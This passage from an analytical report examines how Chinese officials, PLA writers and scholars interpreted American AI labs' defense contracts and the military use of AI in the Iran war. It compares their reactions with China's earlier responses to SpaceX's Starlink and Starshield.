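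This passage is about combat, and Chen did not mention any company, its contracts or its limits. Unlike Jiang, he did not condemn the American use of AI, and he discussed it as a matter of technological rivalry. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concludes that the war "freaked Beijing out" and made China more eager to use AI in its own armed forces. Chen's few sentences on AI could also have come from an official who was impressed by what he saw and wanted China to have it.

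The second reading fits a commentary that the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, published eight days after Chen's article. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary described the war as the first in which a military had used AI throughout its operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing results. It said this use had "validated" AI's military value, and that the PLA must adopt the technology faster to gain the advantage in future wars. It recommended AI that tracks enemies in real time and predicts their intentions.

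The defense ministry and PLA Daily both speak for the Chinese military. Within six weeks, the ministry warned the world about American military AI and PLA Daily held it up as an example. The two positions are compatible, since Jiang asked for human control of AI and never asked armies to do without it. Together they suggest that the PLA saw the war partly as a demonstration of something worth copying.

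The PLA also saw mostly a targeting system. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to find the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven comes from Palantir, not from a frontier lab. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Drawing the Line* (2026), Zhang Aoran reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. A PLA officer could worry a great deal about that rate without caring which language model Palantir used in Maven. But the reports of Claude's use show that a lab's model can reach combat through a contractor, so Anthropic's agreement with Palantir may have mattered more than it appeared to when the two companies announced it.

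### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Any official Chinese reaction that month would be hard to interpret, because Chinese spokespeople had a reason to avoid a quarrel over AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to hold government talks on the subject, according to the Tsinghua University collection.

On June 15 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting on military AI that the technology's spread was an "irreversible trend", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A government that holds this view can demand rules for the use of military AI, but it can't easily object to an army buying it.

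Zhang responded to the agreements in detail in an article published on June 10 through a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai. The article gives a Chinese scholar's view and has no official standing. Zhang points out that buying from eight companies at once weakens all of them, which American coverage of the individual deals could easily miss. The Pentagon says it wants several suppliers so that it never depends on one. In Zhang's view, this also "dilutes the ability of any single company to enforce its own usage policies", because a supplier that objects is easy to replace.

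Google's agreement is Zhang's main example. According to press reports Zhang cites, it allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. But Google cannot veto a lawful government decision. Zhang concludes that a company's restrictions may become "soft principles" once its model is on a classified network, where outsiders have little chance of seeing how it is used.

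If Zhang is right, a company can write limits into a defense contract and still have no way to enforce them, so signing may amount to giving them up. Chinese analysts who accept this would give a lab little credit for insisting on limits when it takes military work.

Zhang is fairly careful about what the evidence supports. On the first day of the Iran war, an explosion killed at least 165 people at a school in the city of Minab, and an American official said anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. Zhang discusses the case but declines to blame AI because public information does not show that Maven or any model caused it, a restraint that a propagandist would have had little reason to show.

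Zhang also reports that the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group working on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion. The requested budget is almost 70 times the combined ceiling of the four July 2025 agreements. A Chinese planner who judges threats by military spending would pay far more attention to the autonomous systems than to the labs.

### Chen in April and in September

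Chen published his *Qiushi* article in April and his article on AI in September, so comparing them is a rough test of whether the May agreements changed his concerns. In April, his example of AI's importance was its use against Iran. In September, military AI was only one of six risks, as Martin reports, and Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber under hacking. The concern he added after May was therefore about what new models could do, not about the labs' work inside the Pentagon's most secret systems.

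The comparison favors the capability-and-chips view only slightly. The April article in *Qiushi* covered national security as a whole, while the September one appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator, whose readers expect to hear about hacking. Chen also had little chance to discuss Mythos in April, because Anthropic had announced it only eight days before *Qiushi* published his article. The order of a list also doesn't necessarily show what its author fears most.

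### Independent companies, or part of the war effort?

Chinese experts discussed the companies themselves more openly than officials did. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, China Daily interviewed Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University.

Sun was concerned that AI companies would give up their limits to win contracts. He argued that punishing companies for keeping safety guardrails teaches the whole industry "to prioritize contracts over constraints", which moves the risk onto the battlefield and into society. He did not treat a contract as a threat in itself. He also noted that people who switched to Claude after the dispute were rejecting "unlimited militarization" rather than all defense work.

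Jiang Tianjiao thought that models like Claude were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that mistakes in battle could make a conflict worse. He warned that the Pentagon's push for deeper use of AI could fuel a global arms race. In its introduction to the interview, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026) repeats that warning and calls for more communication between the major powers. His warning is close to the critics' case in the United States, though he applied it to military integration in general rather than to signing contracts in particular.

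Both scholars described the American companies as independent. Sun said that Washington was punishing them, and Jiang said it was forcing them to choose between national security and ethics, which would be unnecessary if they already belonged to the war effort. Jiang also said that the line between commercial and military "can become increasingly blurred" once a government pushes militarization through, which suggests that he still saw a distinction in March 2026.

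This is some of the better evidence for the military-integration view, because it shows Chinese experts who had not already come to regard American labs as arms of the Pentagon. But it fits poorly with the claim that contracts are what alarms them. By then Anthropic had worked with Palantir for 16 months, and four labs had held Pentagon agreements since July. Jiang apparently thought the line had survived all of that and was threatened instead by the government's coercion. Both interviews also appeared in a state newspaper for foreign readers, and praise for a company that had defied the Pentagon suited China's purposes.

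Zhu Qichao, who works at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, asks in the 2025 essay *AI Empowerment of National Security* how AI can strengthen China's security system. Many of his examples are American, and Palantir is the most prominent company among them. Zhu describes how its Gotham system brings together data that American intelligence agencies had kept apart before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and how its software helped Ukraine recognize targets in images from satellites, drones and social media. He also quotes the boast of Palantir's chief executive that software like this is to ordinary weapons what tactical nuclear weapons are to conventional ones.

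Zhu treats Palantir as a normal part of American military power and does not present its closeness to the government as scandalous or new. His other American examples come mainly from the armed forces, such as a set of four programs that the US military tested in exercises to cut the time between finding and hitting a target from hours to less than a minute. None of the examples in his survey of current uses is a frontier lab's product.

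Zhu's essay shows that at least one influential PLA scholar was used to the idea of American software companies in war and mainly wanted to learn from them. He would probably have been less surprised by the announcement of another supplier than readers who thought of Silicon Valley as civilian. But the essay cannot show that he regarded OpenAI in the same way as Palantir. Palantir built Gotham for intelligence agencies, and an officer could easily distinguish it from a company whose main product was a chatbot.

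Qi Haotian of Peking University is pessimistic for another reason. In his essay for the Tsinghua collection, he argues that the military AI competition is worse than a security dilemma because neither China nor the United States would be satisfied with the status quo even if it felt safe. Each wants to use new technology to change it in its own favor. If so, reassurance would be less effective, and a lab's refusal to work with the military would do little to slow the competition.

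Qi still saw some restraint in Washington despite the Anthropic dispute. He wrote that the United States had partly institutionalized its limits through a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Zhang is less impressed by the directive because the word "appropriate" leaves much room for interpretation.

| Speaker | Main concern | View of the companies |
|---|---|---|
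| Mao Ning, March 2026 | Partnerships to search Chinese networks for flaws | The government asks them to serve its military aims |
| Jiang Bin, March 2026 | Combat use, and also the removal of limits | Names none |
| Chen Yixin, April 2026 | Combat use | Names none when discussing AI in the war |
| Sun Chenghao, March 2026 | Removal of limits | Independent, but under pressure |
| Jiang Tianjiao, March 2026 | Removal of limits and deeper military use | Independent, but the government may change that |
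| Zhang Aoran, June 2026 | Contracts that leave companies' limits without force | Independent, but losing control of their models |
| Zhu Qichao, 2025 | None about contracts; he wants to learn from American uses | Palantir is part of American military power |

### Did breaking Anthropic's limits tell Beijing anything new?

Washington risked losing a leading supplier rather than keep two limits it had earlier accepted, so the dispute looks like a credible signal of how much those limits bothered the Pentagon. A Chinese analyst could not have learned this from a contract on the old terms.

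Chinese planners might also reasonably conclude from the dispute that the Pentagon could requisition any American model in a war, even one from a lab with no contract, because a government that can punish one company for saying no can threaten others. Mao Ning's remark about Washington asking companies to serve its military aims fits that conclusion, and so does Jiang Tianjiao's about companies that must put national security first or face sanctions.

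But if planners draw that conclusion, they learn less from voluntary contracts than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese planner sees a 95 percent chance that the Pentagon could use a lab's model in a war if the lab has a contract. The table shows how much signing a contract adds to that probability, depending on how likely the planner thought such use was without one.

| | Lab without a contract | Lab with a contract | What signing adds |
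|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dispute | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| After the dispute | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

In this example, the dispute adds 35 points to the planner's alarm about every lab that has stayed out of military work. It also makes a new contract matter much less and a refusal much less reassuring. Someone who holds the military-integration view could accept all this and still say that the Pentagon's behavior toward companies is what frightens Beijing. But it would follow that a lab can do little to reduce that fear by refusing contracts.

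The jump from 50 to 85 percent may be too large. The Pentagon told its contractors to stop using Claude rather than seizing it, which is weak evidence that it can take whatever it wants. A planner might have raised the estimate to only 60 percent, in which case a contract would still add 35 points. The strongest reason for a higher estimate is that American forces reportedly used Claude against Iran within hours of the break, and Anthropic's objections had made no visible difference to that operation.

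### What China gained by complaining

Jiang Bin's warning also served China's diplomacy, so it is weaker evidence of fear. He ended by calling for global rules on AI with the United Nations at the center, a long-standing Chinese position that appeals to countries worried about American power. The ministry's English text also says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a demand missing from the Chinese text and evidently added for foreign readers. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) opens with that demand and does not mention *The Terminator*, the film that AFP's report opened with.

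China's own conduct is another reason to doubt that Beijing objects in principle to American AI companies working for the Pentagon. During the Iran war, Chinese companies, some linked to the PLA, used AI and public data to sell information about American carriers and aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many of these companies had grown out of the Chinese government's effort to put private AI to military use. American officials disagreed about how dangerous the products were, and Beijing kept its distance from the war.

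Chen's September article raises the same difficulty. In Cowhig's translation, Chen tells officials to treat AI as a strategic industry and to use the state's ability to mobilize resources nationwide. Chinese leaders who expect companies at home to serve national goals may object to what American companies help the Pentagon do, but still consider it normal for companies to work with their government.

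Beijing could want to embarrass Washington and also sincerely fear what American commanders will do with fewer limits. But its statements are weak evidence of that fear because they commit China to almost nothing. Jiang announced no penalty for any lab, and Mao Ning's promise to protect Chinese networks "with all measures necessary" did not commit China to any specific action. Copying what the PLA saw in Iran could be expensive, but the PLA's interest in doing so came from the combat there, not from a lab's defense contract.

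## Did military ties change how China saw an American company before? The case of Starlink

The frontier labs have worked for the Pentagon too briefly to show how Chinese opinion of them will develop. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has a longer record. It built Starlink, a satellite internet service for the public, took on American military work at the same time, and supplied the network to an army at war. Chinese researchers wrote about it throughout. SpaceX is also one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements.

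### Starlink and Starshield

Starlink is SpaceX's network of small satellites in low orbit, which connects customers to the internet through a portable dish. The low orbit keeps delays short, and there are so many satellites that losing a few hardly matters. SpaceX launched the first 60 in May 2019. By August 2025 it had more than 8,000, about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to the Associated Press investigation *China’s plan to stop Elon Musk’s Starlink includes submarines that can shoot* (Kinetz and Chen, 2025). China does not allow Starlink to operate there, but the satellites pass over the country.

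Starshield, which SpaceX announced in December 2022, is the version of Starlink for governments. It adds cameras and other sensors for observing the earth, room for a customer's own equipment, and stronger encryption for classified data. *Starlink Militarization*, by Zhang, Zhang and Wang of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argues that laser links let the two networks work together, and that this gives the military satellites civilian cover.

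Their article is one of the main sources for the dates below. Another is *Chinese Military Views of Low Earth Orbit Proliferation, Starlink, and Desired Countermeasures* (Wang, Smith and Garafola, 2025), a RAND study of about 120 Chinese articles and ten military textbooks.

| Date | SpaceX and its military users | China |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The US Air Force signs a $28 million contract to test encrypted service | |
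| May to July 2020 | The US Army agrees to test Starlink on its own network | PLA Daily publishes two warnings about Starlink |
| September and October 2020 | The Air Force uses Starlink in a live-fire exercise; the Pentagon orders four missile-tracking satellites from SpaceX | China applies for radio frequencies for its own constellation |
| April 2021 | | China sets up a state company to build the constellation |
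| December 2021 | | China complains to the United Nations about two near-collisions |
| January 2022 | | PLA Daily warns of Starlink "in civilians' clothing" |
| February 2022 | Ukraine starts using Starlink against Russia | |
| Spring 2022 | | Military engineers discuss disabling the network; PLA Daily attacks its "barbaric expansion" |
| December 2022 | SpaceX announces Starshield | PLA Daily reports a step toward militarization |
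| 2023 | | Researchers publish many ideas for countermeasures; diplomats complain at the UN about crowded orbits |
| March 2024 | Reuters reveals a $1.8 billion spy-satellite contract from 2021 | A PLA social media account attacks the deal within two days |

### Before the war in Ukraine

PLA specialists described Starlink as a military project when it was barely a year old. In June 2020 two professors at an army college wrote in PLA Daily that Starlink threatened peace in space. They cited a PLA simulation in which its satellites intercepted all 350 long-range missiles, although the network has no known ability to stop missiles. In July a researcher at the PLA's space university wrote that the US Space Force was relying on SpaceX for satellites that could survive an attack.

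Both articles appeared soon after the Army's agreement with SpaceX, which supports the military-integration view. But Wang and colleagues show that PLA researchers had already spent years following American plans for satellite networks that would be hard to destroy. When Starlink appeared, they believed it fulfilled those plans. The contracts probably confirmed what these specialists already expected.

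Other Chinese writers were calmer. In August 2020, Zhang's *美国SpaceX已部署近600颗“星链”卫星 却存在五大局限* treated Starlink as a commercial network with five weaknesses, including that ordinary phones could not connect to it directly. Zhang mentioned that SpaceX also planned to serve the military, but mainly compared Starlink with Iridium, a satellite phone company that went bankrupt in 1999.

Defense contracts influenced how some Chinese civilian scholars saw SpaceX before Starlink had played a part in any war. *The U.S. Starlink Project and Its Implications from the Perspective of International*, by two researchers at East China Normal University, uses data up to March 2021. The researchers complained that most earlier studies had dealt only with technology and industry. They judged SpaceX by its military ties, much as Washington judges Chinese companies. After listing its military trials and contracts,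 they concluded that the company was a model of "civilian-to-military conversion" and part of a new American form of military-civil fusion.

Their other worries, which had little to do with the Pentagon, were that Starlink might take the best orbits, carry data that Chinese regulators could not control, and reduce foreign sales of Chinese 5G equipment.

Beijing's first formal complaint was about safety. In a note to the UN dated December 3, 2021, China reported that its space station had moved on July 1 and October 21 to avoid Starlink satellites. The note, reproduced in English in Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions with Elon Musk's*, cites a treaty that makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Washington replied that it would have warned China if there had been a significant chance of a collision, according to Breaking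 Defense (2022). A Chinese expert went further than the note, suggesting in Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China’s sensibility* that the Americans might have been testing China's reactions.

### What changed with the war

According to Zhang and colleagues, scholars in China and abroad mostly saw Starlink as an internet business until February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Interest in its military uses grew quickly once Musk had supplied terminals to Ukraine. Kinetz and Chen found the same pattern when they reviewed 64 papers about Starlink in Chinese journals, nearly all of which came out after the invasion.

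That makes wartime use the most likely cause of the change, but the network was also growing fast. Starlink nearly tripled from 1,122 working satellites in March 2021 to 3,236 in November 2022, so Chinese researchers would probably have written more about it even without a war. Kinetz and Chen give no yearly totals, so we can't tell from their count whether the research jumped suddenly or grew steadily.

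At least one of the most alarming papers was probably under way before the invasion, since engineers at a PLA institute that tracks satellites published it in the spring of 2022, only weeks into the war. AIAA's *Chinese Military Analyst Releases Plan to Hack Starlink* (2022) reports that the paper urged China's military to monitor every Starlink satellite. The engineers feared what Starlink could do for American forces, regardless of what it was doing for Ukraine's. They estimated that the network could speed up data links to American drones and fighter jets more than a hundredfold, according to Urgent Communications' *China’s PLA wants to be able to take out Starlink*.

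PLA Daily published its best-known attack on Starlink in May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. South China Morning Post's *Could the US military dominate space via Starlink’s satellite network?* reports that PLA Daily urged the world to be on high alert. According to EurAsian Times, the commentary also listed SpaceX's work with the American military since 2019. A month later, Yu (2022) complained in *Starlink*, an article in the science ministry's newspaper, that a civilian technology meant to benefit humankind was now part of a war.

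The Economist's *Why China fears Starlink* points out that Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, so Starlink's role there did not begin with a Pentagon contract. Musk at first controlled access himself and refused to extend coverage for a Ukrainian counterattack in Crimea. Although his refusal limited Starlink's military use, the PLA's newspaper called Starlink an "accomplice" of a "hegemony-obsessed" United States, and Chinese researchers published dozens of papers about the danger.

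The war in Ukraine showed that a commercial network could guide drones and keep an army connected under attack, and that an American company would take part in a war against a major power. Chinese writers reacted to the network's capability and the company's willingness at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

### Reactions to the contracts themselves

The best evidence that defense contracts alarmed Beijing comes from two later events. PLA Daily published an article on Starlink's "step toward militarization" on December 14, 2022, the same month SpaceX announced Starshield. In March 2024, Reuters reported that SpaceX was building hundreds of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, an American intelligence agency. Two days later, a PLA social media account accused the United States of "shamelessness and double standards", and Chinese commentators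 urged American companies not to "help a villain do evil", according to Dunya News' *China's military, state media slam U.S. after Reuters report on SpaceX spy*. PLA Daily then published a longer commentary warning of "huge challenges" to other countries' security, according to Wong's *China's PLA accuses US of 'militarising space' with Elon Musk's Starshield satellite*.

The state press reported nothing like this after the Pentagon's agreements with four AI labs in July 2025. One likely reason is that China is an obvious target for American spy satellites, while the labs' agreements covered office work as well as fighting. The foreign ministry's March 2026 complaint, which concerned Chinese power grids, fits this explanation. Beijing seems readier to object to a contract when China is plainly one of its targets. The SpaceX contract was also worth nine times the maximum for any one lab.

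Researchers disagree about how much the military ties added to Chinese fear. Kinetz and Chen conclude that SpaceX's closeness to American defense and intelligence agencies, together with its growing global reach, caused most of that fear. Wang and colleagues find that PLA writers took American hostility for granted from the start and became more worried as American capabilities improved. They say PLA writers rarely distinguish Starlink from Starshield and assume that the White House, the Pentagon and SpaceX work toward the same goal.

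The two conclusions can both be true. If PLA writers assumed from the start that SpaceX served the Pentagon, then its military ties are a large part of why its satellites frighten them, but they learn little from each new contract. The distrustful planners in the earlier example were in a similar position, since they put the chance of hostile use at 90 percent before any contract.

Both studies have weaknesses. Kinetz and Chen do not explain how they weighed one cause of fear against another. The RAND study advises the Pentagon against spending much money or time on reassuring China, which suits the US Space Force, which commissioned the study and wants more satellites. The study's sources are mainly military, so they may understate China's economic worries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some PLA authors may exaggerate the danger to get funding.

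### Chinese research on countering Starlink

The PLA has a military reason to fear Starlink. Its main plan for a modern war is to find and destroy the few points on which an enemy's information network depends, so that the enemy's forces can't coordinate. Starlink has thousands of satellites and no obvious weak point. The engineers at the satellite-tracking institute admitted in 2022 that "we don't even know where to begin" with countermeasures, which would also be extremely expensive.

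Chinese researchers have since proposed many. The papers that Kinetz and Chen reviewed include these ideas:

- Submarines that fire lasers at satellites.
- Chinese satellites that follow Starlink's, collect their signals, and damage them with corrosive material or ion thrusters.
- Deepfakes that create false targets.
- Attacks through the company's suppliers, of which more than 140 deal with it directly.

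In 2023 researchers at the PLA's space university suggested less exotic steps: a radar system to track the satellites and a catalog that grouped them by launch. They also wanted SpaceX to share precise orbits, which would help China avoid collisions and find targets. For attacks, they preferred lasers, microwaves and hacking over missiles, because shooting down thousands of cheap satellites one at a time is impractical.

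The papers are better evidence of what worried Chinese engineers than of what the government paid for, because publishing an idea is much easier than building a weapon. Wang and colleagues judged in 2024 that the PLA probably had no effective way to counter Starlink.

Some of the researchers thought the competition would be self-reinforcing. *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun of the National University of Defense Technology, predicts a worsening security dilemma as other countries react to the network. Yu Runze and the Fudan scholar Jiang Tianjiao warned that it could make nuclear powers more likely to misjudge each other.

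### China's own constellations

China's most expensive response was to build its own satellite networks, which it began before Ukraine used Starlink. The five-year plan that started in 2016 included two Chinese projects for internet satellites. In September 2020 China applied for frequencies for a much larger constellation, now called Guowang, and in April 2021 it created a state company, China SatNet, to build it. By then SpaceX was launching satellites in large numbers and the American military had run its first trials of Starlink, but the war in Ukraine and Starshield were still to come. China therefore did not start the project because of the war, though the war may have made it more urgent.

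China also had civilian reasons to build its own satellite internet network. *Development Strategy of Space Internet Constellation System in China* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network as a way to support economic and social development. It also lists problems China faced as a late starter, including a weak position in the contest for orbits and frequencies, dependence on others' technical standards, and poor network security. International rules assign orbits and frequencies to whoever applies first, so China would have had reason to hurry even if Starlink had never worked for the Pentagon.

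Foreign sales are another motive for China's satellite constellations. A second constellation, Qianfan, belongs to a company backed by the Shanghai government. The company has a deal in Brazil and is looking for customers in countries such as Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Pakistan. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that American space capabilities drove China's push into low orbit only "in part".

Progress has been slow. China SatNet launched its first operational satellites in December 2024, almost three years after the invasion of Ukraine. By August 2025 it had 60 of a planned 13,000 satellites in orbit, and Qianfan had 90 of about 15,000. One Chinese estimate puts launch costs at more than $9,600 per kilogram, against about $3,000 for SpaceX. With delays like these, launch dates are almost no evidence of whether the war or Starshield made Chinese leaders want the network more.

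### Where the comparison fails

Satellites can be seen from the ground, and in 2023 researchers at the PLA's National Defense University simulated Starlink's coverage and found that it reached Beijing around the clock. Chinese planners can't observe OpenAI's model on a classified network, so its military use is even harder to distinguish from civilian use than a satellite's. They have to rely on press releases, leaks and spies. They may assume the worst from the beginning, or pay little attention until a leak reveals something specific.

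SpaceX also had no real competitor, so when Musk withheld coverage near Crimea, Ukraine had no similar network to switch to. Frontier labs can replace one another, so one lab's military ties should change Chinese expectations less than SpaceX's did.

A third difference is that Starlink, unlike a chatbot that drafts memos, threatened a particular PLA war plan. A model like Claude Mythos might also threaten one.

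The reasons to build a Chinese version also differ between satellite networks and AI models. Orbits and radio frequencies are limited, and the best ones may be taken before a latecomer launches its network. An American lab's success with a model does not use up anything a Chinese lab needs in the same way, although the two compete for chips and customers.

### What the case would predict for AI labs

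If the AI labs follow Starlink's path, the use of their models in war should change Chinese writing about them more than signing defense contracts did. The Iran war would be their equivalent of Starlink's use in Ukraine. So far the parallel is only partial. PLA Daily attacked Starlink by name, but Chinese officials who discussed AI in the Iran war named no lab in connection with the fighting. One reason may be that the labs' models, which were used through Palantir's software, were less visible than Starlink's dishes.

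Academic papers take longer to appear, and many of the Chinese papers on countering Starlink date from 2023, a year or more after Russia invaded Ukraine. With a similar delay, the first large group of papers about American labs would appear in 2027. If PLA journals are still publishing articles on American military AI that don't name its commercial suppliers at the end of 2027, the labs will have avoided the reputation that SpaceX acquired.

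Old contracts may also matter more in hindsight. After Russia invaded Ukraine, PLA Daily and the military researchers went back to SpaceX's 2019 and 2020 agreements and presented them as proof that Starlink had been a military project all along. Zhang and colleagues criticized other scholars for saying its militarization began only with the war in Ukraine. So although the Chinese reaction to the July 2025 agreements was quiet, Chinese writers could still cite them against the labs years later, after some more dramatic event.

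PLA writers mostly ignored the difference between Starlink and Starshield, so selling the military a separate version of a model probably wouldn't do much to improve how China sees an AI lab. Refusing particular uses might not help much either, judging by the response to Musk's limits on Starlink in Ukraine. But SpaceX never refused military work altogether, so we can't tell from this case how Beijing would have treated a company that did.
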